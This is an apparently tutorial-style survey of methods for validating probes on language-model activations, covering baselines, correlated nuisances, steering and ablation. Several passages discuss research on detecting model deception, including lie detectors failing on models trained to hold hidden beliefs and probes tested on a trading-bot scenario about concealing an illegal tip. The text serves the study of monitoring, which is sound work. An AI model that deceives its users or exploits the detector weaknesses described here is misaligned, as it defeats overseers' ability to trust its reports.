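Suppose many of her test prompts end by asking for option A, B, C or D, and ordinary users' prompts rarely do. A bag-of-words baseline might then reach an AUROC of 0.94, and her probe's 0.95 would be almost no evidence that the model represents being tested. If the baseline reached only 0.65, its features could not explain the probe's score, but she would still have to consider features she left out.

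A baseline can change the interpretation of a probing result. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, at 37 points early in its training. A probe for morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman" against "She greeted the woman", passed 70% accuracy after 1,000 training steps, while a probe for grammatical correctness took 6,000. But a bag of words scored 0.86 on the moral sentences and only 0.59 on the grammatical ones, and across all four datasets in the study, the easier the task was from the words alone, the earlier the probe succeeded. The gap between the two probes may therefore reflect the wording of the datasets rather than the model learning morality before grammar.

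### Held-out words, constructions and paraphrases

Another way to test whether a probe relies on wording is to change the wording between training and testing. The researcher can hold out a word, such as "betray", by removing every example that contains it from the training set and testing the probe on those examples. She can hold out a sentence pattern in the same way. In a paraphrase test, she rewords the test examples without changing their meaning and checks whether the scores stay the same.

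Reblitz-Richardson used 200 pairs of sentences that share an action and differ in one or a few relatively mild words, such as lying to one's parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a younger brother. The dataset has 50 pairs for each of four constructions, in which the moral difference depends on the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. Reblitz-Richardson held out each construction in turn, training the probe on the other three and testing it on the one held out, which shares almost no contrasting words with the others. Average accuracy was 0.848 from the model's activations and 0.598 from a bag of words.

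The comparison with a bag of words rules out a probe that has memorised particular words. It does not establish Reblitz-Richardson's further conclusion that the model reads moral valence from context. A bag of words treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated, so it can't apply what it learns about one to the other. Activations place similar words near each other, so the probe might have learned that pleasant words such as "protect", "safe" and "innocent" go with one label and unpleasant words with the other, without using context. A baseline built on fixed word vectors, like fastText, would test this. Accuracy was highest in the model's middle layers, which suggests that context contributes something but doesn't show how much.

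The paper also describes tests that were not run, including held-out-word tests, paraphrase tests, and a test that breaks the link between the label and surface features such as length. It argues that the held-out constructions make all but the paraphrase test unnecessary, which is doubtful for the reason above. A more direct test would use new sentences in which a pleasant word makes the act worse.

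### A two-part control

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) combines random labels with a surface baseline to study benchmark contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training. The analyst trains a probe to tell the benchmark's questions apart from reference questions that the model has presumably never seen. The probe will use any difference it can detect, such as the differences in topic and vocabulary that arise when the reference questions are newer. Braun cites earlier work in which classifiers with no access to the model separated such sets well.

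The first part of the control reruns the whole procedure with random labels. A score above chance reveals a leak, such as test examples influencing how the analyst scaled the data. The second part is the strongest classifier that the analyst can build from the surface difference between the sets. Braun's version uses character strings, length, punctuation, averaged word vectors from the model's input layer, and how predictable the text is to an independent model. The excess separability at layer ℓ is

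Δ_ℓ = BA_ℓ − BA_surface,

where BA is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two sets.

This subtraction proved unreliable. Braun simulated data with no contamination and varied the number of surface features. A test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so 3% of the time with 96 features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. The larger baselines had to estimate more weights from the same few hundred examples, so their accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570. This widened the gap to the probe even though nothing about the model had changed. Adding surface features to the baseline can therefore make a probe look better than it is.

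Braun instead tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. If the weights w_ℓ given to the layers sum to zero, the surface term cancels:

Σ w_ℓ (BA_ℓ − BA_surface) = Σ w_ℓ BA_ℓ.

This fixes the false alarms from the baseline's size, but wording can also become easier or harder to decode in later layers. Braun estimates this change by splitting the reference questions into two groups and running the probe on them. The estimate is noisy, and accounting for its uncertainty raised the study's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The final procedure found no contamination even in models deliberately trained on benchmark questions, so the study is better evidence about how to build controls than about how to detect contamination.

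Each check counts against a particular explanation of a high score and leaves others open:

| Check | Explanation it counts against | What could still produce the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels fixed for each word or template | The probe memorises labels word by word | A simple surface cue, such as length |
| Shorter description length than for random labels | The probe needs many examples or complex weights to extract the labels | A simple surface cue |
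| Separate random label for each example | Information leaks from the test set | Memorised words, or any surface cue |
| Surface baseline | The features in the baseline account for the score | Features outside the baseline |
| Held-out words | The probe recognises particular words | Similar words with similar activations |
| Held-out constructions | The probe depends on one sentence pattern | A cue common to all the patterns |
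| Paraphrases | The probe depends on exact phrasing | Topic, and anything else the paraphrase keeps |

### Making the comparison fair

A text classifier can also have an unfair advantage over a probe. Researchers often train a probe on one dataset and apply it to another. Suppose they train a deception probe on statements a model made under instructions to be honest or dishonest, then test it on transcripts of a negotiation game. For comparison, they train a bag-of-words classifier on labelled transcripts from the game itself. Unlike the probe, the classifier can then learn quirks of the game, such as a phrase that appears only when the model is hiding a price.

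The fair comparison gives both methods the same training data. With invented AUROCs, all measured on held-out game transcripts, the results might be:

| Training data | Bag of words | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed statements | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Labelled game transcripts | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The probe transfers to the game far better than word counts do (top row), and it keeps a small lead when both methods learn from the target labels (bottom row). Comparing the probe's 0.85 with the classifier's 0.95 would wrongly suggest that the probe is worse than counting words, because only the classifier learned from the target labels here. Reblitz-Richardson's comparison was fair in this respect, since both classifiers trained on the same three constructions.

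The 0.95 shows that wording is enough to predict most of the labels in these transcripts, so a high probe score on them is weak evidence that the probe detects deception. To test whether it does, the researchers would need transcripts in which honest and deceptive negotiators use similar language.

A text baseline can also be too strong. A large language model that reads the transcripts might identify deception better than any probe, but it would do so by understanding them. Its higher score wouldn't show that the probe relies on surface features, because a capable enough reader can work out anything the text determines.

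## Does the score track the intended concept or one correlated with it?

A probe on a model's activations can beat every surface baseline and still measure the wrong concept. Customers who praise a restaurant's service tend to praise its food too, so a probe for good service may partly detect good food.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls the food a nuisance here, meaning an attribute that is distinct from the target concept but may correlate with it. A small example shows why AUROC cannot reveal the problem. Let T be 1 if a review describes good service and 0 if not, and let N be the same for food. One score equals T. The other equals T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the scores are:

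| Service (T) | Food (N) | First score: T | Second score: T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1) | Good (1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good (1) | Bad (0) | 1 | 1 |
| Bad (0) | Good (1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad (0) | Bad (0) | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. But changing only what a review says about the food leaves the first score the same and moves the second by 0.5.

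Training can favour the second score. Real scores are noisy, so a wider gap between the classes usually means fewer ranking errors. If food and service agree in a share ρ of the reviews, and good and bad service are equally common, the second score's average gap is

1 + α(2ρ − 1).

At ρ = 0.9 the gap is 1.4, compared with 1 for the first score, so a probe that also uses the food will often do better on similar reviews. At ρ = 0.5 the gap is 1 and the food only adds noise.

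### Editing only the nuisance

Klein measures a probe's reliance on a nuisance by editing texts so that only the nuisance changes:

CF_N = (average change in the score when only N changes) / (average score gap between the two classes of T).

The change counts as positive if the score rises as N moves towards the value that accompanied T = 1 in training. Klein measures the gap on texts in which T and N are uncorrelated. A CF_N of 0 means no net shift, and 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target's class. The second score in the example has a CF_N of 0.5. Because shifts in opposite directions cancel, Klein also reports the average absolute change.

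The study has four settings. In restaurant reviews, the target is service and the nuisance is food. In short biographies, the probe distinguishes surgeons from nurses and the nuisance is gender. The other two settings use Amazon reviews, and the target is negative sentiment. The nuisance is negation (words such as "not" and "never") in one and use of the first person in the other. Crowd workers had written the restaurant edits for an earlier dataset, and a language model wrote the rest. In the biographies, the model changed only pronouns, gendered nouns and first names.

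Klein trained probes at ρ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on activations from seven layers of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each setting had 70 standard probes of three kinds: the difference between the two classes' average activations, logistic regression, and partial least squares, which looks for a few directions that vary with the labels. Another 35 probes, which Klein calls nuisance-erased, were trained with logistic regression after removing the average difference that the nuisance makes within each class.

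Any edit might move a score a little, so Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms. These edits moved scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap between classes.

The table gives results for Qwen at ρ = 0.9. Two probes count as equally accurate if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in their AUROCs lies within ±0.01. The last three columns show the CF_N of the probe that each selection rule picks.

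| Target and nuisance | CF_N among probes as accurate as the best | Highest AUROC | Highest AUROC on conflict cases | Same, with nuisance-erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Surgeon or nurse, gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Negative sentiment, first person | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Negative sentiment, negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

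In the biographies, 65 probes were as accurate as the best one. Changing the subject's gender moved the occupation score by 9% of the gap between surgeons and nurses for some of these probes and by 42% for others. AUROC was not a useful guide to which probes were more sensitive to gender. Its rank correlation with CF_N, which measures reliance on the nuisance, ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, so more accurate probes tended to rely on the nuisance less in some settings and more in others.

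Checking that a probe responds to the intended concept doesn't show whether it also responds to a correlated one. In the restaurant reviews, every probe close to the best responded strongly to edits that changed the service, by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89 across models and training sets. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the probes had convergent evidence, but many lacked discriminant evidence.

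### Where the reliance comes from

The two Amazon settings indicate that the probes' reliance on a nuisance came from correlations in their own training data. Negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both (66% and 68%). Probes that picked up natural associations from the model should therefore rely more on negation. But when Klein selected training reviews so that each nuisance agreed with sentiment 90% of the time, the probes relied less on negation, with a median CF_N of 0.05 to 0.06, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person.

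At ρ = 0.5, the net effect mostly disappeared. Among probes close to the best, CF_N was within ±0.08 for the biographies and both Amazon settings, but ranged from 0.02 to 0.28 for Qwen on the restaurant reviews. Scores for individual restaurant reviews still moved by a median of 0.25 when the food changed, although many of these shifts cancelled out. One likely reason is that the activations represent good service and good food along similar directions, so a probe for one partly responds to the other even when the two are uncorrelated in the training data.

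If balanced training data are unavailable, a researcher can choose the probe that does best on conflict cases, where target and nuisance disagree, such as good service with bad food. The second score's gap shrinks to 1 − α on these cases, so a noisy probe that relies on food makes more mistakes. This method requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. In the three settings where the usual choice was sensitive to the nuisance, the method lowered CF_N by 0.02 to 0.15, and AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on average. Including the nuisance-erased probes among the candidates lowered CF_N further, with an even smaller drop in AUROC.

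Conflict cases should not be the only criterion, because a score of −N would rank them perfectly. But they can expose serious faults. Klein also trained toxicity probes on online comments, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. At ρ = 0.9, the most accurate probes tended to give harmless comments about these groups higher toxicity scores than toxic comments that mentioned neither.

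### Limits of nuisance-only edits

The edits are the weakest part of Klein's study. The study accepted an edit only if two language models used as judges agreed that it left the target unchanged. They accepted 41% to 93% of edits, depending on the setting, and their agreement with each other was poor to moderate. In the restaurant data, which has human labels, 94% of the accepted edits were correct, compared with 83% of all edits judged. Two other language models flagged problems in 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits, often because the rewording changed the strength of the opinion.

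Some attributes can't be edited in isolation. The judges rejected most of the edits to the toxicity comments, because swapping one group for another often changes the comment's claim. Klein also tested only linear probes and two fairly small models, and tested only one nuisance at a time, so a low CF_N doesn't rule out reliance on some other attribute.

It is harder to check what a probe tracks when the construct is something about the model. Anyone can tell from a biography whether its subject is a surgeon. But if the researcher from the earlier example rewrites a casual prompt in formal language, the model may really become more likely to treat it as a test, and she can't tell whether it did by reading the prompt. She can at least make sure that formal wording is equally common in the known tests and the ordinary prompts she uses for training. Otherwise the probe may learn to detect formality,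 and her comparison of formal with casual prompts will then show the difference she expected.

### Truth probes

Researchers found this problem early in probes for truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a probe by Azaria and Mitchell that classifies statements as true or false from a model's activations. They trained it on statements about topics like animals and cities, then tested it on scientific facts. Accuracy was 0.81 to 0.83, depending on the layer. When they negated the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 0.37 and 0.41, worse than guessing.

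A probe that completely ignored the negation would be wrong wherever it had been right before, so its accuracy would be about 0.18. The actual accuracy was between 0.18 and chance, so the score may have depended partly on whether a sentence's words belong together, regardless of what the sentence asserts. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 0.53 and 0.60.

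Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would have fit the original data just as well, such as being true and commonly believed, or being true and easy to verify online. More data will not eliminate all of these, because researchers can train only on statements they can label with confidence, and such statements tend to be widely accepted and easy to check.

Contrast-consistent search, which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced, avoids labels. It answers each question with both "Yes" and "No", records the activations for each answer, and trains a probe to convert them into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the answers are true. The training objective requires only that the two probabilities add up to 1 and that one of them is close to 0. For each question, the probe minimises

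(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions, not only truth, can satisfy this objective perfectly. For example, let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

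Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether training will find an irrelevant feature, which the proof doesn't establish. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes could tell positive reviews from negative ones before the change, but afterwards they did no better than chance, and many of them separated the prompts by the added word instead.

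It is easier to show that a probe measures the wrong concept than to establish which concept it measures. In another experiment, the prompt stated that somebody called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. The probes may have found the model's representation of another person's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that they may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the answer at the end of the prompt.

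Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar failure without planting any distracting words. Their contrast-consistent probes satisfied the objective almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate, mostly because they had learned to recognise negated sentences. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) also argues that existing truth-probing methods rest on flawed assumptions, and proposes a probe with more than two classes.

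### From falsehood to deception

Even a perfect truth probe might be a poor deception detector, because people can deceive without saying anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of a US court case in which an examiner asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one, which was true but concealed that he had also had one.

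Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer, and an answer that is misleading but not false. For example, a misleading answer about what hippos eat states that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Berger trained truth probes on three models, using either bare statements or short dialogues in which the statement answers a question. Berger then counted how often the probes flagged each kind of answer.

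| Answers flagged as deceptive | Probes trained on bare statements | Probes trained on dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| False | 79% to 84% | 65% to 84% |
| Misleading but not false | 47% to 57% | 64% to 82% |
| Honest (false alarms) | 18% to 28% | 5% to 19% |

The probes trained on bare statements miss about half of the misleading answers, which is a case of what Messick called construct underrepresentation. Training on dialogues helped, and Berger suggests that the resulting probes may have picked up something about deceptiveness. They may instead respond to any poor answer, since many of the misleading answers don't address the question. Testing them on honest but irrelevant answers would distinguish the two explanations.

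The false alarms would be a serious problem where deception is rare. Berger's dialogue probe for Llama flagged 84% of false answers and 7% of honest ones. At those rates, if 10 of a model's 1,000 answers were lies, the probe would catch about 8 of them and also flag about 71 honest answers.

Estimates like these depend on correct labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. They describe three obstacles.

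If researchers train a model to answer wrongly whenever a user's name is Alice, the model may seem deceptive but have learned only a response to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the model's behaviour depends on what the other party believes.

A model that appears deceptive may also be playing a part. In a prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and racing pulse. The benchmark would label this dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about a scenario in which a model plays a trading bot that can conceal an illegal stock tip from its boss. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues,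 among others, have used this scenario to evaluate deception probes. A probe that succeeds there may be detecting the portrayal of a deceptive character, and it might not detect a model deceiving its actual user.

Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Liars' Bench, a dataset for testing lie detectors, counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and wrongly answered a question it would otherwise get right, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). This assumes the model believes the same thing with and without those instructions. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get the model to drop the claim. They think the prompt had changed its belief about its identity, in which case its answer was mistaken but honest.

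One workaround is to use models that write out their reasoning and label a reply deceptive if the reasoning states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider these labels useful, but every positive example then contains language about deceiving, so a probe could pass the test by detecting that language.

They also consider detecting known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, and write that this would catch every case of strategic deception. Berger disagrees, because it would miss statements that are true but misleading. Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions, which partly answers the objection, because someone who has misled a listener with a true statement usually has to lie or confess when asked directly.

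*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models that researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs, which Cooney verified in the models' written reasoning. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, all four detectors worked, and did better on more capable models. On the trained models, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities became much less accurate. Only an AI judge that read the reasoning remained accurate (balanced accuracy 0.82), partly because the verification favoured models whose beliefs were readable in their reasoning. The other detectors may have been tracking the instruction to lie, or the trained models may represent their falsehoods differently. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

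### A probe that passed most of its tests

A grammaticality probe is easier to validate than a deception probe, because researchers can label sentences without knowing anything about the model and can vary correlated properties one at a time. Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable, more plausible and more acceptable to readers, so Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, asked whether a grammaticality probe measures one of these properties instead.

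Li and Kim studied 25 models with a simple probe. It subtracts the average activation of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones to get a direction θ, then scores a new sentence by how far its activation lies along θ. They trained the probe on examples from the linguistics literature and tested it on 67 datasets, each covering a different type of grammatical contrast. A probe counted as successful if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels significantly and by at least 5 percentage points. It succeeded on 13% of the datasets for the smallest model and 94% for the best. Probes trained on the word just before an error, where the sentence could still turn out to be grammatical, detected no difference.

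Li and Kim tested whether the probes relied on probability by training them on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. If the probes had been tracking probability, their accuracy on new sentences should have fallen sharply, but it fell by at most 3.2 percentage points for any model. Testing on implausible sentences lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on average.

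The probes were not completely specific to grammar. In 11% of cases, a probe trained on grammar also worked on a dataset about something else, such as plausibility or factual truth, compared with 56% for other grammar datasets. Li and Kim therefore computed a direction φ for these other properties and removed it from the probe:

θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / ‖φ‖²) φ.

This barely affected performance. Removing the average direction of other grammar probes, however, reduced accuracy to chance, which confirms that the method can remove a signal the probe depends on.

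The evidence is fairly strong that most of these models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a way that probability and plausibility don't explain. The score is much less useful for judging individual sentences. Even in the five models with the strongest signal, successful probes classified only about 67% of English sentences correctly. Averaging over many sentences would reduce the noise, but if one group of sentences were also more plausible than the other, the comparison would still be biased.

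## Does the model use the information that the probe reads?

Removing a direction from a probe, as Li and Kim did with grammaticality, leaves the model itself unchanged. A probe can therefore track exactly the right concept while the model never uses that information to produce its answers. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- The information is present in the activations. A probe supports this claim if it predicts held-out labels and passes the checks on wording and correlated concepts.
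- The model uses the information. To support this, researchers have to remove or alter it inside the model, without touching the input, and show that the output changes more than it does after a comparable edit to something else.
- Changing the information changes behaviour in a predictable way. To support this, researchers push the activations towards or away from the concept and show that behaviour follows.

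In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) showed that models encode properties their task does not require. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data where a property such as verb tense could not help with the answer. Probes could still read the property from the activations. Much of this information came from the models' pretrained word vectors.

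A model may also fail to act on information that would help it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) trained probes on three models' activations to distinguish correct from corrupted tool results. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.993 and 1.000, even when the models accepted both kinds of result.

### Steering

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to see whether behaviour changes. A typical experiment has five steps:

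1. Choose the direction, the layer and the behaviour to measure, using one set of prompts. Then fix these choices and test them on new prompts.
2. Scale the direction so that strengths are comparable. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a strength of 1 as the push that moves the average activation without the behaviour onto the average activation with it.
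3. While the model runs, replace each activation h at the chosen layer with h + αv, where v is the scaled direction and α is the strength.
4. Repeat this for a range of strengths, such as −2, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and record how often the behaviour occurs at each.
5. Do the same with control directions.

At moderate strengths, the effect of steering should grow with strength and reverse when α is negative. An effect from a single large push is weak evidence because the push may have damaged the model. In the study of tool results, steering generally made models accept fewer results, but at the highest strength all three models also became less accurate when the results were correct.

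Researchers can measure how large a push is relative to the activations it changes. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), a study of networks that plan routes, found that a push of strength 3 changed activations by about 15% of their length and a push of strength 10 by about 50%. The larger the change, the more likely the model is processing activations unlike any that real inputs produce.

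Random directions of the same length show the effect of an arbitrary push. *Knocked Off Course* (2026), a study of robot navigation, uses twenty. If the intended direction has a larger effect than any of them, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, because under the null hypothesis each of the 21 directions is equally likely to have the largest effect. With fewer than 19 random directions, the p-value can't be as low as 0.05, however large the effect is.

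Beating random directions is a fairly weak test, because most of them often have little effect on a model's output. In *ORION* (2026), removing eight random directions from a model's final layer changed accuracy by 0.005, while removing the eight along which the activations varied most changed it by 0.150. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds two harder controls: directions computed from shuffled labels, and directions that disturb the model's unrelated outputs by the same amount.

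An orthogonal control direction has no overlap with the intended one. Random directions are already nearly orthogonal to it in high dimensions, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) notes for a model with 2,048 numbers per activation, but an exactly orthogonal control removes the remaining overlap. However, Venkatesh and Mahendran Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, report that orthogonal perturbations steered several models almost as well as the intended vectors. When this happens, the change in behaviour is not evidence that the intended direction is special.

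Another control applies the same direction at the wrong layer, to check that the effect depends on where the model holds the information. However, the layer where a probe works best may be a poor one for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found this in models that process several kinds of media. According to the paper, this happens because a probe works best once the representation is complete, while steering works best a little earlier, before the output word is determined. A supposedly wrong layer might therefore steer better than the probe's own layer, so researchers should choose both layers before testing.

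A more demanding test compares steering with a real change to the input. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) shifts an activation until the probe gives the value expected for a modified input, then measures how closely steering reproduces the effect of that modification. For example, if a probe reads "formal" after steering but the model doesn't behave as it does on formal prompts, the direction leaves out something that affects the model's behavior.

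### Ablation and amnesic probing

Ablation removes a direction from the activations to see what the model can no longer do. For a direction d of length 1 and an average activation μ, the edited activation is

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d.

Suppose an activation's component along d is 5 and the average is 2. Ablation subtracts 3 along d and changes nothing else. Every input then has a component of 2, so d no longer distinguishes between them. Some studies set the component to zero instead, which also shifts the average activation and may push all the model's answers the same way.

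Removing one direction is often not enough, because the same information may lie along several. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) trained a linear classifier for a property, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this on what was left until linear classifiers could no longer predict the property. They then ran the rest of the model and measured how much worse it performed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, summarise the result as showing that how well a probe reads a property need not correlate with how much the model's task depends on it.

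Researchers have to train a new probe after an ablation to show that it removed the information, because rerunning the old probe can't show this. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) did this after erasing a measure of how spread out galaxies are. A probe explained 90.3% of the measure's variance in new galaxies before the erasure, and one trained afterwards explained none. When the study fitted the same kind of eraser to shuffled values, a new probe still explained 90.2%, so the loss was specific to the chosen measure.

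### Completeness and selectivity

An ablation can miss a real effect if it removes too little of the target property, or create a false one if it also removes other information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures the first problem with completeness, which is how fully an intervention changes the target property, and the second with selectivity, which is how little it changes other properties. Hewitt and Liang use the word "selectivity" for a different measure, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels.

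Their test sentences include "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy" and not with "keys". An intervention tries to change the model's representation of the subject from singular to plural. Validation probes, which Canby and colleagues train on separate data, estimate what the edited activation encodes about each noun. Completeness is

C = 1 − δ(P̂, P*),

where P̂ is the validation probe's output, P* is the intended output, and δ is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no property is the difference between the two probabilities. If the probe now gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 and the goal was 1, completeness is 0.9.

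Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's output for the other noun, divided by the largest change possible. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.5, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into a harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

R = 2CS / (C + S) = 2 × 0.9 × 0.625 / 1.525 ≈ 0.74.

This average prevents an intervention from looking good by doing nothing, which would be perfectly selective but not at all complete.

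In tests on BERT, every method traded completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable at all layers. Methods that erased a property were far less reliable than methods that changed it to its other value. The more reliable methods also affected the model's answers more, so some null results in earlier work may reflect weak tools. But these scores depend on the validation probes, which also need validating. Canby and colleagues reduced one risk by training them on sentences in which the grammatical number of one noun did not predict that of the other.

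### When an intervention does nothing

If steering or ablation has no effect, the model may not use the information, or the intervention may not have worked. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) planned for this before running its experiment. The study first steered the model towards a different answer at the point where the model gives its answer. This changed none of 400 answers, so the study called the experiment uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about whether the model used the information.

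An intervention may also show no effect because the behaviour is already at its minimum or maximum. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied a probe that recovered the truth perfectly in a setting where the model never told the truth. Small pushes along the probe's direction had no consistent effect, but the rate of truthful answers was already zero, so the experiment could have detected only an increase.

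The result also depends on the type of intervention. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), steering changed nothing at any strength, but activation patching, which replaces one input's activation with another's, changed behaviour at particular layers. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that removing probe directions from models that solve Sudoku and mazes had little more effect than removing random ones, while replacing the model's entire state had much larger effects. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) defends simple steering along a probe's direction as a test of whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for steering. A null result is evidence that it isn't, but doesn't show that the model ignores the information.

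### When an intervention works through an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a successful intervention can also mislead. They studied subspace patching, which replaces only part of an activation with the corresponding part from another input.

A simplified case has two numbers, a and b. The number a is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers don't use it. The number b affects the output but is 0 for every normal input. The concept therefore doesn't influence behaviour through either number.

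Suppose a researcher now patches the direction halfway between them, (1, 1)/√2. Moving its component from a positive input (1, 0) into a negative input (−1, 0) adds (1, 1), which gives (0, 1). This raises b from 0 to 1 and so changes the model's behaviour. Because the direction also predicts the concept perfectly, she could easily conclude that she has found where the model uses the concept, although she has only activated a dormant route.

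Replacing both numbers would expose the mistake, because (−1, 0) would become (1, 0), leaving b at 0 and the output unchanged. If patching part of an activation has a much larger effect than patching all of it, the researcher should suspect this illusion. Steering along the same direction has the same problem, since it also changes b.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under the definition, and that the examples Makelov, Lange and Nanda found in practice were artifacts of how they trained and evaluated their method. If so, the pattern is not enough to reject an explanation, but it is still a good reason to compare partial with full patches before claiming that the model uses a direction.

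### The best direction for reading is rarely the best for steering

Suppose one number in an activation contains a concept plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise. Moving the activation along the probe's direction changes both numbers by equal amounts, even though only the first contains the concept.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions, from a trained probe's direction to the difference between the classes' average activations. For truthfulness, the probe's direction and those near it barely steered any of the three models tested. In one of the models, Gemma, the difference between averages steered the model but separated the classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well its direction will steer.

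A statistically significant score also doesn't show that a model uses the information. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for a direction linked to models giving in to pressure. In one model, the direction scored 0.632, well above the scores from shuffled labels, but removing it did not change behaviour. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 in a second model also had no effect, while removing one that scored 0.778 in a third reduced flipped answers by 4.8 percentage points. The paper does not set a threshold score, which is reasonable with only three models.

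Despite the title of their preprint, *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari and colleagues found that their probe's direction did affect behaviour. They studied a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.98 on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

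| What Tiwari and colleagues removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The features most aligned with the probe had little effect partly because alignment ignores how active a feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, 16 features changed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as the whole direction. Similarly, *Much Easier Said Than Done* found that a unit's average activity in image-recognition networks helped predict how much removing it would matter. The mistake is therefore mainly to treat a probe's weights as a list of what the model uses.

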